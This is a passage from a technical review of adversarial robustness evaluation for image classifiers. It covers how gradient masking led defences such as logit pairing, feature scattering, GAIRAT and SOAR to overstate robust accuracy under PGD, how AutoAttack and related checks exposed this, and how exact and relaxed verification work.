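On 48 of 49 deterministic models, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points on the other model. Measured accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure on 13 models and more than 30 points below on eight.

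Robust accuracy changed by less than six points for 16 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and fell by 11.5 to 40 points for the other nine. Networks trained with plain PGD were in the first group. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, almost the same as their challenge network's accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. A network from Rice and colleagues, who stopped PGD training early to avoid overfitting, fell from 58% to 53.42%.

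All nine networks with large drops in robustness ended below 44.04%, although six had been reported as more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) cite later work in which carefully tuned PGD training and TRADES performed about equally well. They take this as a sign that changing the training loss can bring little further improvement.

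The table gives Croce and Hein's results for seven CIFAR-10 networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or 0.031. The untargeted DLR attack, which is not part of AutoAttack, helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of targeting particular classes.

| Training method or design | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
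| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
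| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 31.27% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack roughly reproduced the developers' own figures for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, and the sensible and bilateral variants. Changing the loss to DLR lowered accuracy by 8 to 33 points, and targeting each wrong class lowered it by another 7 to 12. Part of the first drop may come from restarts, since the untargeted DLR attack used five and the cross-entropy attack used one.

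### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed adversarial logit pairing for ImageNet, where they found PGD training ineffective. Their method penalises differences between a network's logits on an unaltered image and on a perturbed copy. They reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for PGD training, against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.

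Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used ordinary PGD and measured 0.6% accuracy, compared with the 27.9% the developers had reported. Their attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Accuracy had already dropped substantially when they raised the number of steps in the developers' own test code from 20 to 100, and their final attack used up to 1,000. The loss surface around some images was lower and bumpier than on an undefended network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. They tested the publicly released models, and the developers told them that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased ones, so the 0.6% does not strictly refute the original figure.

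Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the training objective departs from the min-max problem. It applies the classification loss to unaltered images, and it uses perturbations that push images toward a chosen wrong class, so they may not be the ones that raise the loss most.

If the logit pairing penalty squares the differences between logits, a network can also cut it to a quarter by halving all its logits, which changes none of its predictions. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) accordingly argues that logit pairing restrains the logits themselves.

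Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which are related to adversarial logit pairing but need less computation, only made adversarial examples harder to find. Adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its developers claimed. Mosbach and colleagues also warn that the result of a PGD test depends heavily on the attack's settings.

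### Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation

Feature scattering perturbs images so that the network's internal features move away from those of the original images. Adversarial interpolation trains on perturbed images with altered labels. Both methods smooth the labels, training the network to give some probability to the wrong classes. AutoAttack lowered their accuracy by 24 and 32 points, respectively.

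A gradient-free test could easily have supported the original robustness claims. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) used SPSA and PGD to attack networks trained with feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. Accuracy under SPSA was 67.0% for feature scattering and 73.0% for adversarial interpolation, each half a point lower than under PGD. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 39.0% for both.

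SPSA might have done better with more queries, since Gomes used 256 random directions per step for 15 steps, while Uesato and colleagues had used up to 8,192 per step for 100 steps. But Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, also failed on at least 41% of the images where the targeted DLR attack succeeded against feature scattering, and at least 55% against adversarial interpolation. An evaluator who saw gradient-free attacks do no better than PGD could have wrongly concluded that these networks' gradients were reliable.

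### Label smoothing

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of label smoothing. Smoothing with factor δ gives the correct class a target probability of 1 − δ and splits δ equally among the other classes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step perturbations that started from large random noise. Without smoothing, the network had no robustness to 20-step PGD. With δ = 0.75, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%.

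At that setting the correct class has a target probability of 0.25 and each wrong class has about 0.083. A network can match these targets exactly with a correct logit only ln 3, or about 1.1, above the others. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

so when the wrong classes have equal probabilities, PGD tries to move the image towards all nine at once. An attack that aims at one class at a time avoids this.

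Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to weak gradients close to the training images. Weak gradients alone would not stop ℓ∞ PGD, so the gradients must also point in misleading directions. Smoothing had much less effect when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, measured how much of the effect remains under PGD training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without a smoothing factor of 0.5, and tested them with PGD and with their own, stronger attack.

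| Training | Accuracy left by PGD | Accuracy left by the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD training, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing appeared to add almost six points to PGD training's robust accuracy, but it added nothing under the stronger attack.

### Imbalanced gradients

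Pulling inputs towards many classes at once cannot fully explain why PGD failed on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. The margin loss pulls towards only the highest-scoring wrong class, but when Ma, Huang and colleagues attacked the two defences with it, accuracy remained at 69.56% and 73.12% respectively, and the attack was no more effective than one using cross-entropy.

They propose another explanation. The margin loss combines two goals, raising the top wrong logit and lowering the correct one, and one goal's gradient can overwhelm the other's. In their example, an input at 0 belongs to class 1, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct logit quickly and the wrong one slowly, so the loss rises and PGD ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct. Moving left to −2 would have fooled the classifier, and an attack that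 tried only to raise the wrong logit would have moved left.

Their best evidence comes from running 20-step PGD with each goal separately. On a PGD-trained network, raising only the top wrong logit worked less well than using the full margin, as expected for an attack with less information. But raising only that logit worked better on the feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, bilateral and sensible networks.

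The margin decomposition attack builds on this result. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it optimizes only one of the margin's two terms, switching terms at each restart. For the other 80, it optimizes the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and gradually shrinks to zero. The attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained with adversarial interpolation to 45.07%, compared with 73.05% under PGD and 50.85% under the best of four rival attacks. It beat the best rival by more than two percentage points on six of 17 adversarially trained models.

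The full margin's gradient still points in the direction that raises the margin fastest at the current image, whichever logit contributes more. Imbalance can therefore misdirect an attack only where the local slope poorly predicts the loss further away. Ma, Huang and colleagues also devised a ratio to measure imbalance, but it predicts failures poorly. For example, a method called MART had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training, but its robustness under their attack was more than 11 points higher.

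When both attacks targeted every wrong class in turn, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss worked almost as well as margin decomposition, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.52 points more. Targeting every class was not always enough. On adversarial interpolation, a targeted margin attack with small fixed steps left 66.30% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD left 37.53%. Auto-PGD's large first steps plausibly explain the gap, because they carry the search away from the flat region around the original image.

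### Geometry-aware reweighting

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each image in the training loss by how many PGD steps the network withstands on it, with less weight for images on which it withstands many. Zhang and colleagues (2021), who developed GAIRAT, reported 53.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, about seven points more than with plain PGD training.

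Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the model and changed the attack only by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy. The perturbation limit was 0.031, and the longer attack they reported took 40 steps from each of five random starts.

| Training | 20 steps, as reported | 20 steps, logits × 10 | Longer attack, as reported | Longer attack, logits × 10 |
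|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling weakened the attack against PGD training, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by about ten more points and eliminated GAIRAT's apparent advantage. Running more PGD steps would not have revealed this, since even 200 small steps barely changed GAIRAT's accuracy.

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restores vanished gradients, and they compare this with Croce and Hein's rescaling test. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, and multiplying them makes saturation worse. It seems more likely that GAIRAT's logits were too close together. If two wrong classes have logits 0.5 apart, cross-entropy gives the higher one 1.6 times as much weight as the lower. After the logits are multiplied by 10, the ratio is 148, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class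 with the highest logit, much as it would with the margin loss.

The 43.27% is an upper bound, because Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on this network. Gomes ran it on a published GAIRAT model, which had 58.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.5% under PGD. Hitaj and colleagues cite a similar figure, 59%, for a version trained on additional images.

### SOAR

SOAR penalises curvature and slope instead of training on fully developed adversarial examples. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, replaced the loss around an image with its second-order Taylor approximation and derived an upper bound on how much any allowed perturbation could raise that approximation. Their penalty is

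R = ½(dε² + 1) · E‖Mz‖

where d is the number of pixel values, z is a vector of Gaussian noise, and M is a matrix that combines the loss's gradient and Hessian.

Early versions of the penalty led to gradient masking. When a network is correct and very confident, its gradient and Hessian are both close to zero, so the penalty is too small to have any effect. Training then produced networks with nearly 100% confidence in their predictions. Ma, Faghri and colleagues therefore computed the penalty one PGD step away from the image, where the network is less confident.

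This did not fully solve the problem. The table compares SOAR with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using the same small ResNet-10 architecture and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. SimBA is a gradient-free attack that uses class scores.

| Attack | Accuracy left, SOAR | Accuracy left, PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 42.86% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 50 restarts | 54.20% | 42.55% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 53.40% | 41.57% |
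| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 18.25% | 38.99% |
| FAB | 20.22% | 39.68% |
| Square Attack | 35.94% | 47.84% |
| SimBA | 68.57% | 47.27% |

The 18.25% comes from one part of AutoAttack, so accuracy under the full test would be at most 18.25%. Qian and colleagues had earlier measured 19.66% with the full test on a SOAR network of a different size.

SOAR's robust accuracy was 11 to 13 points higher than that of PGD training under every attack that used cross-entropy, but about 20 points lower under the two gradient-based attacks that did not use it. Of the two gradient-free attacks, SOAR did better under SimBA and PGD training did better under Square Attack.

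Ma, Faghri and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to cross-entropy attacks, may partly mask its gradients, or may rely on an approximation that is too loose at this limit. They also argue that masking cannot account for all the improvement, because neither gradient-free attack reduced accuracy to zero. That shows the network has some robustness, but not that it has more than PGD training provides. Even at half the limit, SOAR's accuracy under targeted Auto-PGD was 52.64%, compared with 60.11% for PGD training.

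### How often gradient-free search was needed

The reported robustness of every adversarial training variant described above fell without a gradient-free attack. Using more attack steps was enough for adversarial logit pairing, rescaling the logits was enough for GAIRAT, and a targeted attack with a different loss was enough for the others.

In Croce and Hein's study, nine CIFAR-10 networks fell more than 11 points below their reported robust accuracy. On seven, accuracy was 13 to 90 points lower under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss than under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. On the other two, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had already reduced accuracy to 8.16% and 2.06%, far below the reported 32.32% and 15.5%, so running PGD better was largely enough to break them.

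The gap between AutoAttack and its best gradient-based component is an upper limit on what Square Attack added. Croce and Hein tested 40 deterministic models on datasets other than MNIST. Square Attack added at most 0.3 points on 31 of them and at most 2.2 points on eight others.

The exception was k-winners-take-all, a network design that keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Its output jumps as activations enter or leave that group, which makes its gradients unreliable. FAB found no adversarial examples, and the strongest gradient-based attack in AutoAttack left 32.34% accuracy. The gradient-free Square Attack left 20.44%, and with ten restarts and twice as many queries it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

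On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more than the strongest gradient-based attack in AutoAttack on eight of the nine models. On the ninth, both Square Attack and targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. The gap was two points for Mądry and colleagues' network, although well-tuned PGD had matched Square Attack on their challenge network.

### RobustBench and attacks since AutoAttack

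RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, so the figures that misled developers before 2020 no longer determine its rankings. In 2026, Bunzel reported 75.28% accuracy under attack for RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network, about 31 points more than Mądry and colleagues' network keeps. Croce and Hein had already identified extra training data as a real improvement by 2020. A network from Carmon and colleagues that used extra data kept 59.53% accuracy under attack, only three points below its reported figure.

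On ImageNet, where the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255, AutoAttack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy from a reported 33.38% to 27.6%. In a later comparison by Djilani and colleagues, it made the most robust RobustBench models misclassify about a quarter of the images.

Stronger ensembles have lowered accuracy only slightly further than AutoAttack. Ma, Huang and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack and Square Attack with two versions of margin decomposition. On 17 CIFAR-10 models, the new ensemble lowered accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points more than AutoAttack, and on two models it did slightly worse. The PGD-trained network in their tests had 44.45% accuracy under both ensembles. The new ensemble improved most on AutoAttack against feature scattering and sensible adversarial training, against which PGD had originally failed.

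Qian and colleagues' Hessian-free attack is an outlier because its reported gains over AutoAttack are larger. Neither their comparison nor the one by Ma, Huang and colleagues covers the current CIFAR-10 leader. The most robust network that Ma, Huang and colleagues tested kept 62.54% accuracy, and the best PGD-trained or TRADES network in Qian and colleagues' comparison kept 43.70%.

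## Tests and proofs that separate masking from robustness

A model that withstands AutoAttack may still have adversarial examples that none of AutoAttack's four attacks found. Researchers can check for them by comparing several attacks and looking for results that would be impossible if every attack worked properly, or by trying to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

### Warning signs of a failing attack

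Athalye and colleagues listed several behaviours that suggest obfuscated gradients, and Carlini and colleagues later recommended similar checks for every evaluation. Each check compares an attack's result with what should happen in theory.

An iterative attack searches the same perturbation set as a single-step attack but takes more steps, so it should succeed at least as often. If FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, misleading gradients probably sent PGD's later steps in the wrong direction. But poor settings can cause the same result on a model with useful gradients. Starting from the original image, ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, while a single FGSM step moves it by the full 8/255 allowed. A masked model can also pass this check. On Goodfellow's 255-level staircase, both attacks get a zero gradient and fail on every image, so FGSM does not outperform PGD.

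A gradient-free attack can beat a gradient-based one because the gradients are misleading, because the tester ran the gradient-based attack badly, or by chance. On the MNIST challenge network, the problem was how PGD was run, and tuning let it match Square Attack. Chance may explain a result from Gomes, who tested a CIFAR-10 network PGD-trained at 16/255. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network kept 38.0% accuracy under PGD and 36.0% under SPSA. The SPSA results are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so the difference may be only two images.

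With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. If the model still classifies an image correctly, the attack has failed on that image. The cause may again be the settings, since 20 steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 40/255 even without a limit. Reaching 100% success is only weak evidence that the attack works under a small limit, because an attack can miss adversarial examples close to the image and still succeed when larger perturbations are allowed.

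A related check is to raise the perturbation limit gradually. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit, and a measured rise proves that the attack missed adversarial examples at the higher limit. Accuracy that stays level is more ambiguous. A classifier that rounds MNIST pixels to black or white may lose almost no accuracy between limits of 0.1 and 0.2, because the rounding removes most of those perturbations.

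Athalye and colleagues also suggested sampling at least 100,000 random points from the perturbation set. If one of them fools the model on an image where PGD failed, PGD missed an adversarial example that random sampling could find, which is a sign of gradient masking. Randomised models can show this sign for a different reason. If a model mislabels an unaltered image once in 10,000 tries, 100,000 samples will almost certainly include an error, even if the perturbations have no effect.

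Random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples in high dimensions, so its failure to find them is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose a linear classifier gives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image weights of equal magnitude. Within an ℓ∞ limit, PGD can lower the margin by 96 times the standard deviation of the change that uniform random noise causes. Even if a tenth of that reduction is enough to fool the model, a random sample succeeds less than once in 10²⁰ tries. Putting a fine staircase function in front of this classifier would stop PGD, and random sampling would not reveal the masking.

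### How the signs perform on real networks

The table gives the accuracy Gomes measured for seven CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 8/255 unless stated otherwise. The developers of the gradient-clipped network trained it in the ordinary way but capped the size of the gradients used to update its weights.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
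| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training, catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| GAIRAT | 66.5% | 66.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
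| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The gradient-clipped network passes all these checks. PGD beats FGSM and SPSA, and accuracy falls as the perturbation limit grows, reaching zero when there is no limit. But AutoAttack fools the network on every image, including the 11.5% that PGD missed.

PGD overstated the accuracy of feature scattering by at least 28.5 percentage points, yet SPSA was only slightly stronger than PGD, and the attack with no perturbation limit succeeded on every image. Doubling the perturbation limit was more revealing. Accuracy fell by 6 points for feature scattering and 3.5 for adversarial interpolation, compared with 28 for GAIRAT and 21.5 for the PGD-trained network.

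As a further check, Gomes proposes being suspicious when a stronger attack lowers accuracy much further than a single-step attack does. This check flags the gradient-clipped network, but also the undefended ResNet-18, where FGSM left 43% accuracy and PGD left none. The ResNet-18 has no robustness to overstate, and PGD easily reveals this.

### Why passing every test is not enough

All these checks compare attacks with each other, so they cannot reveal a weakness that every attack misses. For example, a network could be robust except for a hidden rule that makes it give the wrong label whenever 20 particular pixels exactly match a secret pattern. If the pattern always lies within the allowed limit of 8 brightness levels, each pixel has up to 17 allowed values, and the chance of hitting the pattern at random is about one in 4 × 10²⁴. Large perturbations would still fool the network in the ordinary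 way, and PGD would outperform both FGSM and SPSA, so the network would pass every check even though its true robust accuracy would be zero.

Real networks are unlikely to contain such a rule by accident, but less contrived cases exist. Popovic and colleagues built a defence that relied on obfuscated gradients and still passed the checklist from Athalye and colleagues. They objected that researchers had begun to treat this list of common symptoms as a sufficient test.

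The comparison between gradient-free and gradient-based attacks is particularly weak when the gradient-free attack is the poorer optimiser. Suppose PGD fools a share a of the test images, and masking hides adversarial examples on a further share h. A gradient-free attack that succeeds on a fraction q of all vulnerable images then fools q(a + h) of the test set. It beats PGD only if

h > a(1 − q) / q

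If PGD fools 50% of images and q is 0.8, masking has to hide adversarial examples on more than 12.5% of the test set before the gradient-free attack fools more images than PGD. If q is 0.4, the threshold is 75%, which is impossible because PGD failed on only 50% of images. In the ImageNet tests by Djilani and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded at most about 0.4 times as often as AutoAttack. At that ratio, comparing overall success rates reveals masking only if masking hides adversarial examples on more than one and a half times as many images as the gradient-based attack fools.

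Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive. With q at 0.4 and 5% of images hidden from PGD, the gradient-free attack fools only 22% of the test set, but that includes 2% on which PGD failed, or 200 proven PGD failures in a test set of 10,000.

### How recent papers use these checks

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found masking in classifiers that had no defence. They trained several networks to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots, then attacked them with Auto-PGD. The table gives the accuracy under attack of two ResNet-20 networks, one trained only on unambiguous bubbles and the other also trained on borderline marks.

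| Training images and loss used in the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only, margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 0% |

On the network trained with borderline marks, numerical saturation made accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rise as the perturbation limit grew, which true robust accuracy cannot do. One image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so the wrong class had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The software returned exactly zero, and the gradient vanished. Random starts did not reliably help, because the gradient could vanish again after the first step. Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference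 between the two logits, and the attack then succeeded on every image at 4/255.

The network trained only on clear bubbles shows that a warning sign does not always mean the reported accuracy is wrong. The unlimited cross-entropy attack failed on every image, so the gradients were useless to it. But the margin attack also failed on every image at 8/255, so 100% may well be the correct accuracy at that limit.

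Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to test a different family, kernel-based classifiers. A kernel machine scores a new image by its similarity to each training image. Random feature classifiers approximate these similarities by evaluating many waves at the image, with frequencies drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the kernel. SPSA lowered accuracy much more than PGD and Auto-PGD did only on classifiers that approximated the Laplacian kernel.

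Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the Laplacian kernel's frequency distribution, which produces some extremely high values. A simple function shows how high frequencies can mislead a gradient:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function f has slope 1 + 10 cos(1000x). It rises with x over all but very small distances, but its slope is negative at about 47% of points, so an attack that follows the gradient often steps the wrong way. SPSA instead estimates the slope from f(x + 0.01) and f(x − 0.01). For this function, the estimate always lies between 0.46 and 1.54, so it has the right sign.

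Yadav and colleagues infer that classifiers approximating the Gaussian kernel have no gradient masking, because SPSA was weaker against them than the white-box attacks. That does not follow, since SPSA may have been the poorer optimiser. All the image attacks in the study used cross-entropy, so a problem with that loss would have affected SPSA as well. This matters for the study's main claim, that kernel machines are naturally more robust than neural networks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy at 40/255 without adversarial training, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Attacking the margin instead of cross-entropy would be a simple test of that surprising result.

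Two papers on new defences report AutoAttack results alongside their own masking checks, which shows how much such checks can miss. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, added perturbed images from the previous training epoch to the TRADES training loss. To rule out gradient masking, they raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000, which lowered accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%. Using 20 restarts instead of one lowered it to 51.82%. They conclude that the attack had reached its full potential. But in their main experiment, a similar network had 49.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.97% under PGD with five restarts, so PGD had converged without finding the worst perturbations. The gap was almost as large for plain TRADES, at 2.9 points, so the new method probably added little masking.

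In the other case, the defence itself seems to weaken PGD. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that scales down some of a network's internal signals. They built it from differentiable operations to avoid obfuscated gradients, and checked it against the guidelines from Athalye and colleagues. The table compares a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a version trained with the module and tested with it off and on.

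| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With the module, switched off for testing | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| With the module, switched on | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on raised accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the module's apparent benefit at test time therefore comes from masking that weakens PGD. Training with the module did help, making the network 2.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the ordinary PGD-trained network, even with the module off. The module may weaken PGD by making the network less confident. Under PGD, the network's average confidence in correct predictions was 61%, compared with 81% for the ordinary network, and low confidence had also weakened cross-entropy attacks on networks trained with label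 smoothing. Gonçalves and colleagues claim the improvement holds under every attack, but under AutoAttack the total gain was three points.

### Attempts to measure masking directly

Gomes wanted a cheap number that would measure masking in the way that validation accuracy reveals overfitting. He tried five:

- **Gradient size** at the unaltered image.
- **FGSM–PGD similarity**, the cosine similarity between the perturbations that the two attacks produce.
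- **PGD collinearity**, the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive steps.
- **Linearisation error**, the relative difference between a logit at a perturbed image and its value predicted from the gradient.
- **Boundary agreement**, the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest point found on the decision boundary.

He recommends FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity, which correlated well with the gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. Boundary agreement performed worst. Gradient size would have missed two important cases, feature scattering (0.021) and adversarial interpolation (0.022), because their values were almost the same as that of PGD training (0.020).

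The table compares FGSM–PGD similarity with the number of percentage points by which PGD overstated accuracy relative to AutoAttack.

| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| FGSM training, catastrophic overfitting | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.12 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 34.5 |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 28.5 |
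| GAIRAT | 0.68 | 8.0 |
| PGD training | 0.72 | 2.0 |

A low similarity means that the first gradient is a poor guide to the rest of the perturbation set. This weakens FGSM, which takes only one step, but PGD can change direction at later steps. On the two networks with the lowest scores, PGD found every adversarial example that AutoAttack did. It fell furthest short of AutoAttack on networks with middling scores. Gomes validated the measure against the failure of FGSM, so it mostly predicts whether gradient masking will defeat FGSM, which few researchers now rely on. The scores also vary with network design, so he advises comparing each network with a robust one of the same architecture.

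In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues (2022) examined the attack instead of the model. They proposed six indicators that software can compute from an attack's run, and matched them with remedies.

| Indicator | What it detects | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or missing | replace the offending operation with a smooth one |
| Unstable predictions | the output changes between identical queries | average the gradient over many queries |
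| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but moved on and returned a later, harmless point | return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | the loss was still improving when the attack stopped | use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | the perturbation fools the substitute but not the target | attack the target itself |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit | change the loss or the attack |

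These indicators are more useful than a comparison of success rates because the tester can use them to find what to fix. Silent success, for example, is a programming mistake unrelated to the model. But the indicators can miss cases where PGD converges smoothly to a poor local maximum. On a network trained with feature scattering, the gradients were about as large as on a PGD-trained network and the unlimited attack succeeded on every image. An evaluator could therefore see few of these indicators, or none, even though PGD overstated accuracy by 28.5 points.

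### Exact verification

A verifier works with ranges of values instead of the slope at one point. For example, a filter like those that masked the gradient in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network might compute ReLU(x − 0.5) for a background pixel x. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, x ranges from 0 to 0.3, so the output is provably zero. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2, x ranges from 0 to 1, so the output can reach 0.5 and the verifier has to work out how that affects the rest of the network.

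Mixed-integer programming carries this reasoning through the whole network. It minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The verifier describes the network as follows:

1. Let each pixel vary within its allowed range.
2. Write each layer's weighted sums as linear equations.
3. For each ReLU unit with input s and output t, compute bounds l ≤ s ≤ u that hold for every allowed perturbation.
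4. If u is at most 0, set t = 0. If l is at least 0, set t = s.
5. Otherwise, introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

   t ≥ 0,  t ≥ s,  t ≤ u·a,  t ≤ s − l(1 − a)

6. Minimise the correct logit minus each wrong logit in turn.

The constraints in step 5 reproduce the ReLU exactly, because they force t = s when a is 1 and t = 0 when a is 0. If every minimum in step 6 is positive, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify that image. If one is negative, its solution is an adversarial example. Gradient masking can't affect the result, because the solver never follows the gradient of the loss.

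The difficulty is the number of units that could be either on or off. With 100 such units, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Solvers rule out most combinations in large groups, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of these units.

### How close PGD came to the exact answer

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex, an exact solver, to find the smallest perturbations that fool a small MNIST network. It proved that adversarial training increased the size of these perturbations by a factor of 4.2 on the images it examined. An iterative gradient-based attack usually found perturbations only slightly larger than the minimum. This is direct evidence that adversarial training can produce real robustness, although it comes from a handful of images and a network far smaller than those in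 most evaluations.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) extended exact verification to the whole MNIST test set, using an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 and a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to be easy to verify. The solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest. PGD had found them for about 4.1%, so it missed roughly 30 images in 10,000.

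On a PGD-trained network of the same design, PGD succeeded on about 4.1% of images and the solver on about 4.2%, but the solver ran out of time on others, so the true share of vulnerable images could be as high as about 7%. PGD training does not push a network's units to stay clearly on or off, which makes these networks harder to verify, even though they are the ones for which a proof would be most informative.

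Tjeng and colleagues' solver found more adversarial examples than PGD did in every network they tested. The gaps at this perturbation limit are small enough to rule out severe masking on the network they verified fully, but not on larger networks or at a limit of 0.3, where thresholds matter more.

### Convex relaxations

A verifier can save time by giving up exactness. A convex relaxation drops the on-or-off variable and lets each uncertain unit take any output in a triangle that contains the true ReLU:

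t ≥ 0,  t ≥ s,  t ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l)

The relaxed problem is easy to solve because it has no whole-number variables. It allows everything the real network can do and more, so a positive minimum still proves robustness. A negative minimum is inconclusive because the solution may use outputs that the real units can't produce.

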